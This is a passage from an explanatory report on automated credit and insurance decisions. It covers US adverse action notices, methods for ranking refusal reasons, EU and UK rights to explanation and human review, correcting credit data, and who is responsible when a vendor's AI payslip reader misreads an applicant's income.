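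On the other hand, four out of five borrowers with a 20 percent risk of default will repay, and each of them gets a loan that the software would have refused. If the model overestimates the whole group's risk, later applicants benefit too, whereas a lender that never checks may go on refusing them for years. Choosing by chance is at least impartial between people with the same estimated risk. Applicants who lose the lottery are refused, as they would have been anyway.

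This argument weakens quickly as the risk rises. At a 50 percent risk, the lender would expect to harm as many borrowers as it helped, and it would learn little that is useful, because no plausible correction to the model would make such loans profitable. A defensible lottery would stay close to the cut-off and, like the test of underwriters' refusals, leave out anyone who clearly cannot afford the loan. The lender should also tell borrowers that they are part of a trial and offer easier terms to those who fall behind, even though this may slightly distort the results. Even a small lottery is hard to justify for mortgages, because a family that defaults can lose its home and defaults usually take years to appear.

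## Explaining a refusal and reconsidering it on request

Audits cover only a sample of the people whom software refuses. The rest have to find any mistake themselves, so they need the lender to explain the decision adequately and be willing to reconsider it. US federal law deals mainly with the explanation, while European law also gives many applicants a right to have a person reconsider the decision.

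Ana, an invented applicant, wants a personal loan from an American online lender. The lender uses a points scorecard. It approves applicants with 200 points or more, refuses those below 180 and sends the rest to an underwriter. Ana gets 150 points, so the software refuses her.

### The notice

The lender must tell Ana the result within 30 days of receiving a complete application. Because it has refused her, it must send an adverse action notice, which US law requires when a lender refuses credit or worsens its terms. Under Regulation B, the notice must either state the specific main reasons or tell Ana that she can ask for them within 60 days. The lender can't simply write that she did not reach the qualifying score or meet its internal policy.

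Under the CFPB's official commentary on this rule, *Comment for 1002.9*, a reason must be a factor that the lender actually considered or scored, even if its connection with repayment is not obvious. If the lender refused Ana a loan because of the age of her car, it must tell her so. But it need not explain how or why a factor counted against her, so it can write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence". The commentary sets no fixed number of reasons but states that more than four are unlikely to help. If the lender refused the loan under a fixed rule, such as one against lending to anyone who has declared bankruptcy, it must name the factor that triggered the rule.

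The commentary also covers decisions that software and people share. If the scorecard alone led to the refusal, the reasons must come from the scorecard. If the applicant passed the scorecard and an underwriter then refused, the reasons must come from what the underwriter reviewed. If the applicant scored in the middle band and an underwriter then refused, the reasons must come from both. A lender therefore can't let its software write every notice from the score. If an underwriter refused someone because an employer was about to close, and the notice lists only card balances, the applicant will try to fix the wrong problem.

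Because the lender used a credit report, the Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA) entitles Ana to further information. The lender must name the credit bureau, explain that the bureau did not make the decision, and tell her that she can get a free copy of the report and dispute errors in it. It must also disclose any credit score it used, with up to four key factors that lowered the score, or five if one is the number of recent inquiries. The lender must still give its own reasons, because the bureau's score and the lender's scorecard may weigh the same facts differently. The FCRA also applies to insurers that refuse someone or charge more because of a credit report, whereas Regulation B covers only credit.

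### The withdrawn circulars on complex models

In 2022 and 2023, the CFPB published two circulars on how these duties apply to complex models. In the first, *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), it told lenders that they may not use a complex algorithm that leaves them unable to give specific and accurate reasons, as ABA Banking Journal's *CFPB to lenders* (2022) reported.

The second, the CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2024), dealt with the sample form attached to Regulation B, which offers a checklist of common reasons. Lenders could not pick the closest item if it did not accurately describe the real reason. If a lender cut someone's credit limit because of where they shopped, "purchasing history" would probably be too vague, and the lender might have to identify the type of shop or goods. Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *CFPB Calls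 for Increased Specificity and Accuracy on Reasons for Credit Denials* (2023) objected that this was far more specific than the sample form, which uses phrases such as "unable to verify income". It also pointed out that the guidance had little to do with AI, since it would apply to any lender that used unusual data.

The CFPB withdrew both circulars on May 12, 2025 (*Withdrawn Guidance*). But the circulars only interpreted the law, and withdrawing them did not change Regulation B or its commentary. The CFPB's 2026 rewrite of the regulation did not remove the notice requirement either. According to Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026), the rewrite dealt with disparate impact, the discouragement of applicants and special-purpose credit programmes. A lender that can't explain its model's refusals therefore still breaks the rule. Liput's *CFPB Issues AI Underwriting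 Guidance On Adverse Action Notices* (2026) describes a "Circular 2026-03" that repeats this point, but the description fits the 2022 circular so closely that the number may be a mistake.

The withdrawal matters more for unusual data, such as shopping habits. If a model scored purchases at pawnshops, the better reading is that those purchases are the factor, just as the age of a car is. But no CFPB circular now supports that reading, so a lender can argue that "purchasing history" names the factor and that the commentary does not require it to explain how the factor counted, and a court may have to decide.

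### How a lender picks the main reasons

Ana lost points on every factor in the scorecard, and the lender has to decide which losses were the main ones. The commentary allows the lender to compare her points on each factor with the average either for applicants who only just passed or for all applicants.

| Factor | Ana's points | Average of those who just passed | Ana's shortfall | Average of all applicants | Ana's shortfall |
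|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment history | 40 | 45 | 5 | 75 | 35 |
| Share of card limits in use | 25 | 45 | 20 | 50 | 25 |
| Length of credit history | 20 | 38 | 18 | 42 | 22 |
| Time in current job | 30 | 37 | 7 | 40 | 10 |
| Recent applications for credit | 35 | 37 | 2 | 43 | 8 |
| Total | 150 | 202 | 52 | 250 | 100 |

If the lender gives Ana two reasons, the first method names her card use and the length of her credit history, while the second names her payment history and her card use. They disagree because her poor payment history distinguishes her from applicants in general but hardly from those who just passed, many of whom had also missed payments and made up the points elsewhere. If the lender gives four reasons, both methods name the same four in a different order.

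Neither list shows Ana how to get the loan. If the maximum score for card use is 60, paying off her cards would add 35 points and bring her total to 185. An underwriter would then read her application, but she would not get automatic approval.

Machine-learning models make the choice harder because they do not give each fact a fixed number of points. Ben, another invented applicant, has high card balances, several recent applications for credit and a missed payment. His lender's model estimates a 25 percent risk of default. The lender can feed the model versions of his file in which some of these facts have ordinary values instead:

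| Unfavourable facts left in the file | Estimated risk of default |
|---|---|
| None | 4% |
| High balances | 6% |
| Recent applications | 5% |
| Missed payment | 12% |
| High balances and recent applications | 17% |
| High balances and missed payment | 14% |
| Recent applications and missed payment | 13% |
| All three | 25% |

High balances and recent applications each add little risk alone but a lot together, perhaps because people in financial trouble often have both. The simplest way to rank the three facts is to change one at a time in Ben's real file. Ordinary balances would lower his risk by 12 points, no recent applications by 11, and no missed payment by 8, so the two main reasons for refusing him are his balances and his recent applications.

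A popular alternative uses Shapley values, an idea from game theory for dividing a joint result among those who contributed to it. It starts with the ordinary file, adds the unfavourable facts one by one in every possible order, and averages the increase in risk that each fact causes. As a formula, fact *i* gets

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(|N|-|S|-1)!}{|N|!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big],$$

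where *N* is the full set of unfavourable facts, *S* is any group of them that does not include *i*, vertical bars mean the number of facts in a set, and *v* is the model's estimate with that group in the file. High balances add 2 points in the three orders where they come before the recent applications and 12 in the three where they come after, an average of 7. Recent applications add 1 or 11, an average of 6. The missed payment always adds 8. By this method, the missed payment is the first reason and the balances are the second.

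Both calculations are correct, but they measure different things. Shapley values divide up the whole 21-point difference between Ben and the ordinary file. Changing one fact at a time shows what would have happened if only that fact had been different, and its three figures add up to 31 because it counts the combined effect of balances and applications twice. The difference matters to Ben because the lender from the earlier examples refuses anyone whose risk is above 16.9 percent. Without the missed payment, his risk would be 17 percent and the software would still refuse him. Without the recent applications, it would be 14 percent and an underwriter would read his file.

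The commentary accepts any method whose results are substantially similar to those of its two scorecard methods. This standard is hard to apply in Ben's case, because both scorecard methods assume that each factor has its own points. A lender should choose a method before it sees the results, write down why, and run a second method on a few thousand past refusals to see how often the reasons differ. If they differ in a third of cases, it would be better to list more reasons than to treat one method's list as correct.

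The lender should also group related variables before ranking them. Suppose a model has separate variables for missed payments in the last 6, 12 and 24 months, each adding 3 points of risk, and one variable for time in a job, which adds 5. Time in the job comes first if the variables are ranked separately, but missed payments come first, with 9 points, if they are grouped. Regulation B does not let lenders leave out a main reason, and splitting it into three small ones has the same effect.

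### Rights to an explanation and a human review in Europe

The EU's GDPR gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions about them. The Court of Justice explained what this means in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), decided in February 2025. A mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit bureau Dun & Bradstreet found her credit inadequate.

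The judges held that the bureau had to explain, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles it had actually applied to her data to reach the result. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. They suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. For Ben, that would mean telling him that without the recent applications his estimated risk would have been 14 percent instead of 25. An American notice does not have to include anything like this.

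The judgment also limits the trade-secret argument SCHUFA used to withhold its weightings. A company that considers some of the information secret must give it to the data protection authority or the court, which then weighs the two sides' interests and decides how much the applicant may see. National law can't set a general rule that denies access whenever a trade secret is at stake.

These rights depend on the decision being automated in the GDPR's sense, which the SCHUFA judgment widened but did not make easy to define. The EU's new Consumer Credit Directive, which has applied since November 20, 2026, avoids much of that difficulty. Its Article 18 applies whenever a lender's assessment of creditworthiness *involves* automated processing of personal data, even if a person makes the final decision. The applicant can then ask for human intervention, which includes three things:

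- a clear explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing and its effect on the decision;
- a chance to give their own point of view;
- a review of both the assessment and the lending decision.

The lender must promptly tell refused applicants about the refusal, any automated processing behind it and how to contest it. A customer who got a red light at one of the German banks described earlier could use these rights without first proving that the front-desk adviser had only followed the software. However, Article 18 does not set a deadline for the review or require a different person to carry it out. The Directive also excludes mortgages and most loans above €100,000, and it takes effect through national laws, which may differ in detail.

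Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a narrower right. It covers decisions with legal or similarly significant effects that a company bases on the output of certain high-risk AI systems, including those that assess people's creditworthiness or set prices for life and health insurance. A person who believes that such a decision has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights can ask for a clear explanation of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision, but Article 86 gives them no right to a new decision. It applies only where other EU law does not already provide a right to this explanation, so it will probably matter more to insurance applicants than to borrowers. When it takes effect depends on the Act's timetable for high-risk systems. Software that only follows rules written by people may fall outside the Act's definition of AI, whereas Article 18 of the Consumer Credit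 Directive covers any automated processing.

When software alone makes a significant decision in the United Kingdom, the lender must inform the applicant about it and let them comment on it, in addition to providing the human intervention and the right to contest mentioned earlier. These rights do not apply if a person took a meaningful part in the original decision, so an applicant may first have to find out how the lender reached it.

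| Rule | When it applies | Explanation | Human review on request |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Regulation B | Any refusal of credit | Specific main reasons | No |
| EU Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18 | Creditworthiness assessments that involve automated processing | Logic, risks and effect on the decision | Yes |
| EU AI Act, Article 86 | Significant decisions based on certain high-risk AI systems | Role of the AI system and main elements of the decision | No |
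| UK data protection law | Significant decisions made solely by software | Information about the decision | Yes |

### Which explanations help people find mistakes

All these rules are based on the assumption that an explanation helps people recognise a bad decision. In *Credit where credit is due*, Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues (2025) tested this for the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates lenders in the United Kingdom. They recruited 8,860 UK adults online and showed each five invented credit card applications. Participants had to accept or challenge the decision on each one, and earned money for every correct answer.

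Two of the five decisions were correct, an acceptance and a refusal. The other three were wrongful refusals. In one, the algorithm used a debt collection record that the applicant did not have. In another, it relied entirely on debts that had gone to collectors and did not use an income of £180,000. In the last, it left out an income of £280,000. The researchers used a simple model of missed payments, which they had built from real credit files, to decide which refusals were wrong.

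All participants saw the same applicant profiles, but each was randomly assigned one of four kinds of explanation. The first listed all the data available to the algorithm, with the source of each item and the average for past applicants, but did not show which items mattered. The second listed only the data the algorithm had used and how important each item was. The third gave the importance, source and average of each item used. The fourth added the exact decision rule, such as "if debt collection accounts are below 0.5, accept". The table shows the results for the first explanation and how far the others differed from it, in percentage points.

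| | All available data | Data used and their importance | Combination | Combination plus rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judged correctly, all five cases | 82% | −3 | −4 | −7 |
| Challenged the wrong debt record | 92% | +2 | +2 | 0 |
| Challenged reliance on one fact | 77% | −6 | −6 | −18 |
| Challenged the failure to consider income | 51% | −11 | −15 | −20 |
| Felt confident about challenging a wrong decision | 72% | +6 | +4 | +4 |

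People who saw all the available data were best at noticing faulty logic, but about 2 points worse than two of the other groups at noticing the wrong debt record. People who learned more about how the algorithm worked felt more confident but judged its decisions less well. They were also 12 to 16 points more likely to think they had enough information.

Belton and colleagues suggest that a rule encourages people to check whether the lender followed it instead of asking whether it makes sense. A wrong entry may also be hard to spot in a long list of data. The experiment was not designed to test either explanation. But 94 percent of the first group accepted the correct refusal, about the same as in the other groups, so its members were not simply more inclined to challenge everything.

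Everyone in the experiment received an explanation, so it can't show whether explanations help. The faulty decisions were also unusually easy to spot, since few people who are refused a credit card earn £280,000. Participants judged strangers' applications and lost money if they challenged a correct decision. Real applicants know their own circumstances better and have much more reason to challenge, even when the lender is right. The messages reproduced in *Annex. Credit where credit is due* (2025) also stated that the algorithm did not make decisions alone, which may have reassured some participants.

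Even so, the results show a weakness in reason-based notices. An adverse action notice resembles the explanation that listed only the data used, because it names what counted against the applicant and leaves out what the lender ignored. For the man with the severance payment, "no current income" would have been specific and accurate, but he would not have learned from it that the software had nowhere to record the money he was going to live on. A lender could attach a short list of the data it held and ask the applicant what was wrong or missing. The FCA results suggest keeping this list separate from the main reasons and testing the letter on real applicants by counting the errors they find rather than asking whether they liked it.

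### Correcting the data

Suppose Ana's notice names her payment history as the first reason. She orders her free credit report and finds a missed payment that belongs to someone with a similar name. She disputes it, and the bureau normally has 30 days to investigate. Once it removes the entry, she gets 75 points for payment history instead of 40. Her total rises to 185, which is high enough for an underwriter to read her file.

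If the lender had compared her with people who just passed and given only two reasons, the notice would not have mentioned her payment history, and she might never have checked it. This is a good argument for giving four reasons when the two methods disagree. It is also an argument for comparing applicants with all other applicants when the aim is to expose wrong data, because an error stands out more against ordinary records than against weak ones.

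Monthly complaints to the CFPB about credit reporting rose from about 70,000 in January 2023 to more than 460,000 in October 2025, according to Goodwin's *Credit Reporting* (2026). The most common complaint was about inaccurate information, and some people reported that investigations of their disputes took more than 30 days. A complaint does not prove an error, and the rise may partly reflect easier or automated ways to complain. The day the CFPB withdrew the two circulars on refusals, it also withdrew one on how thoroughly credit bureaus must investigate disputes.

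Correcting the report does not reopen the lender's decision. Under federal law, Ana may have to apply again, and she could get the same answer if the lender still has the old data on file. Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189*, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, goes further. It covers automated tools that materially influence decisions in several fields, including lending and insurance. After an adverse decision, people can ask for instructions on correcting wrong personal data, and for human review and reconsideration "to the extent commercially reasonable". The right to correct data applies only to facts, and not to scores or predictions, so Ana could challenge the missed payment but not the 150 points.

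The Colorado law does not cover tools that only summarise information for a person to review. If an underwriter refused someone after reading a misleading AI summary, and no score or recommendation was involved, the applicant would not have these rights.

Colorado's attorney general adopted rules on November 19, 2026. National Law Review's *Colorado Adopts AI Rules Covering Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026) reports that a company deciding whether to grant a review may weigh the cost, the potential harm to the applicant, technical feasibility and the availability of qualified staff. If it declines a review as commercially unreasonable, it must support that decision with specific evidence. A federal court order temporarily restricts enforcement of the law while a lawsuit continues.

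An August draft of the rules included the principle from the CFPB's withdrawn 2022 circular. Under that draft, a company that cannot accurately explain the principal reasons for an adverse decision would not comply, according to National Law Review's *Colorado Unveils New Proposed Rules Implementing Revamped AI Act* (2026).

### A second decision by a person

Colorado's definition of human review is a useful starting point for any lender or insurer because it describes what the reviewer does. The reviewer must be trained, have the authority to approve, change or override the decision, and consider the relevant primary evidence available. They may not default to the software's output, and must have enough information to understand its main factors and limitations. Ana's reviewer would therefore need to open the corrected credit report and her payslips, not only a summary of them.

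According to the law firm Seyfarth, the August draft added that the reviewer should, where feasible, be neither the person who made the first decision nor that person's subordinate. This matters because people are often reluctant to admit their own mistakes or contradict their boss. MultiState's *Colorado Releases Draft Regulations for AI Law and Chatbot Safety Act* reports that the draft would give companies 10 days to acknowledge a request and 45 days to complete the review, and would bar reviewers from using automated decision tools.

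That last restriction would protect the reviewer's independence, but it might also let more errors through. In the field experiments on overrides, people caught more of an algorithm's mistakes when they could see the reasons for its decisions. A reviewer could get both benefits by recording a provisional decision before looking at the reasons for the refusal, as in the test of underwriters described earlier.

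A lender could combine these elements in a procedure like this:

1. The refusal letter gives the main reasons, lists the data the lender used and explains how to ask for a review. The applicant can reply in free text and attach documents.
2. A member of staff acknowledges the request within two working days and asks for anything obviously missing, such as a pension letter.
3. The lender corrects any wrong data and runs the software again. If the new result is an approval, it approves the loan without further delay.
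4. Otherwise, an underwriter who had no part in the first decision reads the original documents and the new evidence. This person can approve the application, change the terms or uphold the refusal without needing the first underwriter's consent.
5. The lender replies within ten working days, or explains what it is waiting for. If it upholds the refusal, it responds to the applicant's evidence and gives the reasons for the new decision, which may differ from the old ones.

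These deadlines are much shorter than the 45 days in Colorado's draft. A 45-day review is of little use to someone who needs a car to start a job next week. For a home purchase, the lender may need to act even faster, because the seller can find another buyer. Resolving a credit report dispute may take longer, but the lender can still consider a bank statement that shows the payment.

Rerunning the software in step 3 can show that correct data would have led to an approval, but it won't help people whose case depends on a fact the software can't record. They need step 4 even though their score hasn't changed. A lender that offers only an automatic rerun would have twice refused the man with the severance payment.

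### Counting reversals

The lender should record how many applicants ask for a review, how many refusals it reverses and why. Suppose it refuses 10,000 people in a year, 600 ask for a review and 90 then get a loan:

| Reason for the reversal | Number |
|---|---|
| The original data were wrong | 50 |
| The applicant supplied new evidence | 30 |
| The reviewer judged the same evidence differently | 10 |

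The lender reversed 90 of the 600 refusals it reviewed, which is 15 percent of those reviewed but only 0.9 percent of all 10,000 refusals. Neither percentage measures how many refusals were wrong. The 15 percent can't be applied to the other 9,400 because people who ask for a review probably have better cases. The 0.9 percent leaves out the many people with good cases who never ask. If a random audit had found serious errors in 3 percent of refusals, about 300 would have been faulty. Even if all 90 reversals were among those 300, the reviews would have corrected fewer than a third of them.

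A low reversal rate can mean that the first decisions were good or that reviewers approve whatever their colleagues decided. The lender can find out which by including some refusals with deliberate errors among the cases it gives reviewers. It should also track the loans that result from reviews. If 85 of the 90 borrowers repay and 5 default, the loans earn 43,000 at the amounts used earlier, or 19,000 after subtracting the 24,000 cost of the 600 reviews. If four more of the borrowers defaulted, the lender would lose money, so one year's results are weak evidence about whether reviewers are too generous. If the law gives applicants a right to a review, the lender can't stop offering reviews even if they lose money.

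Reversal rates from other lenders would make these figures easier to judge. Regulation B, Article 18 and the British safeguards do not require lenders to publish such rates. None of the field studies of overrides or interviews with bankers described earlier measured how often a refused applicant's request changed the result. The Chinese loan officers' overrides are not comparable, because they happened before the applicant received an answer. An applicant choosing between two lenders therefore can't readily tell which lender's reviews ever change a decision.

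The reasons for reversals are more useful to the lender than the overall rate. If 20 of the 50 data errors came from the same credit bureau confusing people with similar names, other refused applicants probably have the same problem. If several reversals involved pensions that were about to start, the application form needs a field for future income. The lender can search its past refusals for the same pattern and reopen those cases itself. Few people appeal, as Cigna expected of its patients, so a lender that corrects an error only for those who complain may leave most of the others affected with the wrong decision.

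## Assigning responsibility when a decision is wrong

When a lender finds that it has wrongly refused someone, it has to work out who caused the mistake, who must correct it and who pays. Several companies and people have usually contributed to the decision, and each can blame another.

Suppose Dana applies to a bank for a personal loan. She earns 1,500 every two weeks, or 3,250 a month. She enters the monthly figure on the form and uploads a payslip, which the bank processes with a document tool rented from a vendor. The tool, which uses an AI language model, records 1,500 as her monthly pay. The bank's scoring model combines this with a credit bureau's report and estimates a 15 percent risk of default. With the right income, the estimate would have been 4 percent, and the bank would have approved her automatically under the cut-offs from the earlier examples. Instead, her application goes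 to an underwriter with 120 files to clear that day. The screen shows "verified income: 1,500" beside a rent of 900, and the underwriter signs the refusal.

The error began six weeks earlier, when the vendor updated the tool and it stopped recognising two-week pay periods on one payroll company's payslips. By the time anyone notices, the tool has misread about 320 of the bank's 8,000 applications, and the bank has refused 70 people like Dana whom it would otherwise have approved.

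### Who could have noticed

The credit bureau did nothing wrong, because its report on Dana was accurate and did not include her income. In the United States, the bureau must give her a free copy of the report and investigate anything she disputes. But the refusal notice has to name the bureau, so Dana may spend weeks looking for a mistake in the bureau's data when only that data was correct.

The vendor had the first chance to catch the error. Before releasing the update, it could have tested the new version on a few thousand old payslips with known answers. It was also the only party that could see the same payslips causing trouble at several banks. Yet it owes Dana very little directly. She has no contract with it, and the Equal Credit Opportunity Act probably doesn't cover it, because the Act applies to those who regularly take part in credit decisions and the vendor only reads payslips.

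The bank had both the 3,250 that Dana declared and the 1,500 from the tool. If the tool normally finds less than half the declared income for 1 percent of applicants, and the update raised this to 5 percent, about 13 of the 267 applications on the first working day would have shown such a gap, instead of the usual 3. A daily count would probably have exposed the fault almost at once. The bank also owes Dana the most, starting with the reasons for the refusal. It might write "income insufficient for amount of credit requested", a phrase from Regulation B's sample form. That would match what the bank considered, but Dana would not learn from it that the bank thought she earned 1,500.

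The underwriter could have found the error by taking a few seconds to open the payslip, which showed the dates of the pay period. If the bank had told its underwriters to compare the income with the payslip and given them time to do it, the underwriter was careless. But if the bank labelled the income figure "verified" and allowed 3.5 minutes per file, the underwriter did the job as the bank had designed it.

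The bank's head of consumer lending never saw Dana's file and wasn't expected to. But this manager had approved the purchase of the tool and the target of 120 files a day, and could have found out by asking that nobody was checking the tool's output.

Correcting Dana's file alone would leave 69 other people with a wrong refusal. The bank should rerun all 320 misread applications, because some of the people it approved may have received smaller loans or higher rates than they should have. An examiner framework that a US bank regulator issued in November 2026 covers much of this case. According to Legal 500's *Hallucinated Fees And Rates As A Compliance Risk* (2026), the framework suggests that after such an error a bank identify everyone affected, assess the harm to each person and have someone independent verify that the work is complete.

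### What a bank keeps when it outsources

Under the *Interagency Guidance on Third-Party Relationships*, which the Federal Reserve and two other US regulators issued in 2023, a bank has the same responsibility to obey the law whether it does the work itself or pays another company to do it. The bank therefore can't answer Dana's complaint by blaming the vendor.

The bank can protect itself in its contract with the vendor. The guidance lists terms to consider, including notice of significant operational changes, independent audits and a right to have problems fixed. It also warns against performance measures that reward speed or volume without regard for accuracy, so a bonus for reading each payslip within five seconds would be a mistake. If the tool runs on another company's language model, that company is in effect a subcontractor with which the bank has no contract, so the bank may want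 the vendor to accept liability for errors that originate in the model.

Contracts often limit how much a vendor must pay. Suppose the vendor charges 0.50 per application, the bank receives about 70,000 applications a year, and the contract caps the vendor's liability at one year's fees, or 35,000. Rereading 320 files at 40 each costs the bank 12,800. If all 70 wrongly refused applicants had a 4 percent risk of default, the bank also lost an expected profit of 568 on each, or 39,760. Its losses total 52,560, which is 17,560 more than the cap. If the contract also excludes lost profits, the bank recovers only the 12,800. None of this money goes to Dana, who may have borrowed elsewhere at a higher rate.

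A small bank may be unable to negotiate changes to a vendor's standard contract. In that case, the guidance recommends that the bank decide whether it can accept the remaining risk, and consider using another vendor or doing the work itself.

Regulators plan to replace this guidance. Their proposal of September 11, 2026 would still leave banks liable for what their vendors do in regulated banking, but it would drop the lists of contract terms and give more weight to a bank's own reasonable judgement (Morrison Foerster, *Banking Agencies Issue Proposed Updated Third-Party Risk Management Guidance*, 2026). The 2023 guidance remains in effect until the regulators adopt a final version (National Law Review, *Banking Agencies Propose to Replace the 2023 Third-Party Risk Management Guidance*, 2026). The public can comment until December 16 (Newsroom America, *Four Federal Regulators Extend Comment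 Period on Third-Party Risk Management Guidance*, 2026).

The proposal could matter in a case like Dana's because it changes which vendors deserve the closest attention. Under the 2023 guidance, significant effects on customers can be enough to make an activity critical. Under the new test, as Morrison Foerster describes it, a relationship is higher-risk if a disruption could cause a non-trivial violation of law or material harm to the bank's finances. National Law Review adds significant disruption for customers to that list, and also a material likelihood that the harm will occur. A tool that leads to 70 people being wrongly refused loans might escape notice under Morrison Foerster's narrower reading, since the bank lost only about 50,000.

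Some regulators have wanted vendors to take more responsibility. In June 2024 Michael Hsu, then acting head of the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, said that most of the responsibility for AI fell on the companies using it and too little on those supplying it. He proposed following the model of cloud computing, where customer and supplier divide responsibility for security and maintenance according to the level of service (ABA Banking Journal, *Hsu*, 2024). Fannie Mae already does something similar when it relieves lenders of responsibility for income figures from approved calculators.

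This makes sense for the vendor and the bank, because the vendor can test the tool far more cheaply than each of its customers can. But each side may assume the other is checking the tool. Dana also needs one company that has to answer her, whatever the two have agreed about costs, and the bank is the only one she has dealt with.

### Guidance on models and on generative AI

For 15 years, American banks organised their work on models around guidance known as SR 11-7. On April 17, 2026, three regulators replaced it with SR 26-2, announced in the Federal Reserve's cover letter, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The new text, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, is meant mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It recommends that a bank name the individuals responsible for developing, validating and monitoring each model. It also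 recommends "effective challenge", which means critical review by experts who are independent enough to be objective and have enough standing in the bank to get things changed.

A bank that buys a model may not be able to see the model's code or data. Under the SR 26-2 guidance, it should still learn how the model works, validate it and compare its results with actual outcomes. But regulators will not criticise a bank merely for departing from the guidance. They can act only if poor model management leads to a violation of law or to unsafe or unsound practices.

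SR 26-2 covers the scoring model in Dana's case but not the document tool, because it excludes generative AI, which produces text or other content, and agentic AI, which carries out tasks on its own. It also excludes rule-based software with no statistical theory behind it, such as the rules behind the German banks' traffic light. The scoring model worked as its developers intended, and a validation team that tested it with correct incomes would have found nothing wrong. The fault was in the income figures it received, and the bank could easily have had one team responsible for the model, another for the vendor, and nobody for the figures passing between them.

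The regulators still expect banks to use their own risk management for tools that SR 26-2 leaves out, and the OCC has had a framework for examining such tools at national banks since November 4, 2026. The framework, which uses the Trump administration's term "Super Intelligence" for AI, guides the agency's examiners and creates no new duties for banks. Its main principle is that controls should depend on the consequences of a failure, not on how sophisticated the technology is.

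Crowell & Moring's *OCC’s AI Examiner Framework* (2026) sets out the framework's four illustrative tiers:

| Tier | Typical features | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1, critical | Acts directly, with effects that are large and hard to reverse | Real-time credit decisions, automatic payments |
| 2, high | Acts directly or weighs heavily in decisions, while a person monitors it | AI-assisted underwriting, messages that an AI agent sends to customers |
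| 3, moderate | Supports decisions, and a person must review its output | Summaries of documents for internal credit memos |
| 4, low | Takes no direct action and has no access to customer or financial data | Answers to employees' general questions |

A tool's tier depends on how the bank uses it. Suppose Dana's bank had first bought the document tool to summarise payslips for underwriters, who also read the originals. That use is close to the Tier 3 example. When the bank connected the tool to its scoring model, the tool began to influence underwriting heavily, as in Tier 2. For applicants whom the software approved or refused alone, the tool became part of a real-time credit decision, as in Tier 1. The tier changed even though the vendor had changed nothing, so a bank that classified the tool only when buying it would still be treating it as a summariser.

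The framework distinguishes a human in the loop, who reviews and approves an output before the bank uses it, from a human on the loop, who monitors an independently working system and can step in. According to National Law Review's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Banks’ Use of “Super Intelligence”*, a reviewer needs the expertise, information, authority and capacity to reject or change an output or halt the system, and the OCC warns banks against treating review as a formality. Dana's underwriter had the authority but lacked the capacity and the information, with only 3.5 minutes and a screen that did not show Dana's declared income.

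Examiners may nevertheless have little power to make the bank change. Crowell & Moring explain that since November 2 the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, another bank regulator, have made it harder to issue a "matter requiring attention", a formal demand to fix a problem. Examiners must now find either a violation of banking-related law or an imprudent practice that poses a material financial risk. A loss of some 50,000 is hardly a material financial risk to a bank, and if the bank's notices accurately listed the factors it considered, it may not have broken the law on notices either. Examiners can still raise the weakness informally, but Dana's protection would then depend largely on the bank's willingness to act.

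### Insurers in the United States

State regulators supervise American insurers and work through the NAIC. Its 2023 model bulletin is a template that about half the states have adopted, according to Mondaq's *AI Regulation In Insurance*. The NAIC uses it to ask insurers to run a written programme for governing their AI systems, including those they buy. Mondaq's *NAIC Intensifies AI Regulatory Focus* quotes the NAIC's position that state insurance law applies "regardless of whether decisions are made by humans, algorithms, or third-party vendors". If Dana had applied for life insurance and a tool had misread her blood pressure, the insurer, like the bank, could not have shifted the blame to the vendor.

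Twelve states have been testing a set of questions for examiners to ask insurers about their AI, now called the AI Risk Evaluation Supplement. Legal 500's *NAIC Releases Version 7.0 Of Its AI Risk Evaluation Supplement* (2026) reports that regulators planned to present version 7.0 for adoption at a meeting in mid-November 2026. Under this version, examiners consider whether a reviewer has real authority to reverse a decision and the experience to judge the tool, and whether the insurer can show that its review process works. They look at override rates and ask for documents instead of relying on managers' descriptions.

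That is better than asking whether a human reviews the decision, though a rate alone can mislead, as the underwriter with 97 percent agreement showed. Version 7.0 has a more serious gap. It lets regulators leave out simpler predictive models and rule-based systems, on the grounds that regulators already see them when insurers file their rates, but a wrong blood pressure reading does just as much harm in a simple formula as in a complex model.

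Insurers will also have to show who is accountable for each system, according to Mondaq's *NAIC Summer Meeting Sharpens Focus On AI, Data, And Technology Governance* (2026). A presentation at the NAIC's August 2026 meeting listed dependence on third parties among the factors that make a use of AI riskier. This includes whether the insurer can test, challenge and override a system it did not build.

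### Providers and deployers under the EU's AI Act

The AI Act assigns duties by role. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses the system in its work. The Act classifies systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, except those used to detect fraud. It also classifies systems that assess risk and set prices for individuals in life and health insurance as high-risk, but not systems for home and motor insurance.

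A provider of a high-risk system must manage its risks, check the quality of its training data, document and test the system, and build in automatic logging. Under Article 14, it must also design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. A deployer must follow the instructions, choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, monitor the system, and suspend it if it presents a serious risk. It must also ensure that the input data are relevant, as far as it controls them. Before first using a system for credit scoring, or for pricing life or health insurance, the deployer must assess how it could affect people's fundamental rights.

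If Dana's bank were in the EU and had built its own scoring model, it would be both provider and deployer. As provider, it would have to design the underwriter's screen so that someone could tell where the 1,500 came from. As deployer, it would have to give the underwriter the training and authority to question the figure.

The vendor whose update caused the error might have none of the provider's duties for high-risk systems. The Act exempts some systems that perform only a narrow procedural task, and its preamble gives the example of turning unstructured data into structured data, as a payslip reader does. But if the bank built the tool into its high-risk scoring system, the two companies would need a written agreement giving the bank the information and technical access it needs to comply. EU law thus relies on a contract at much the same point as the American guidance does.

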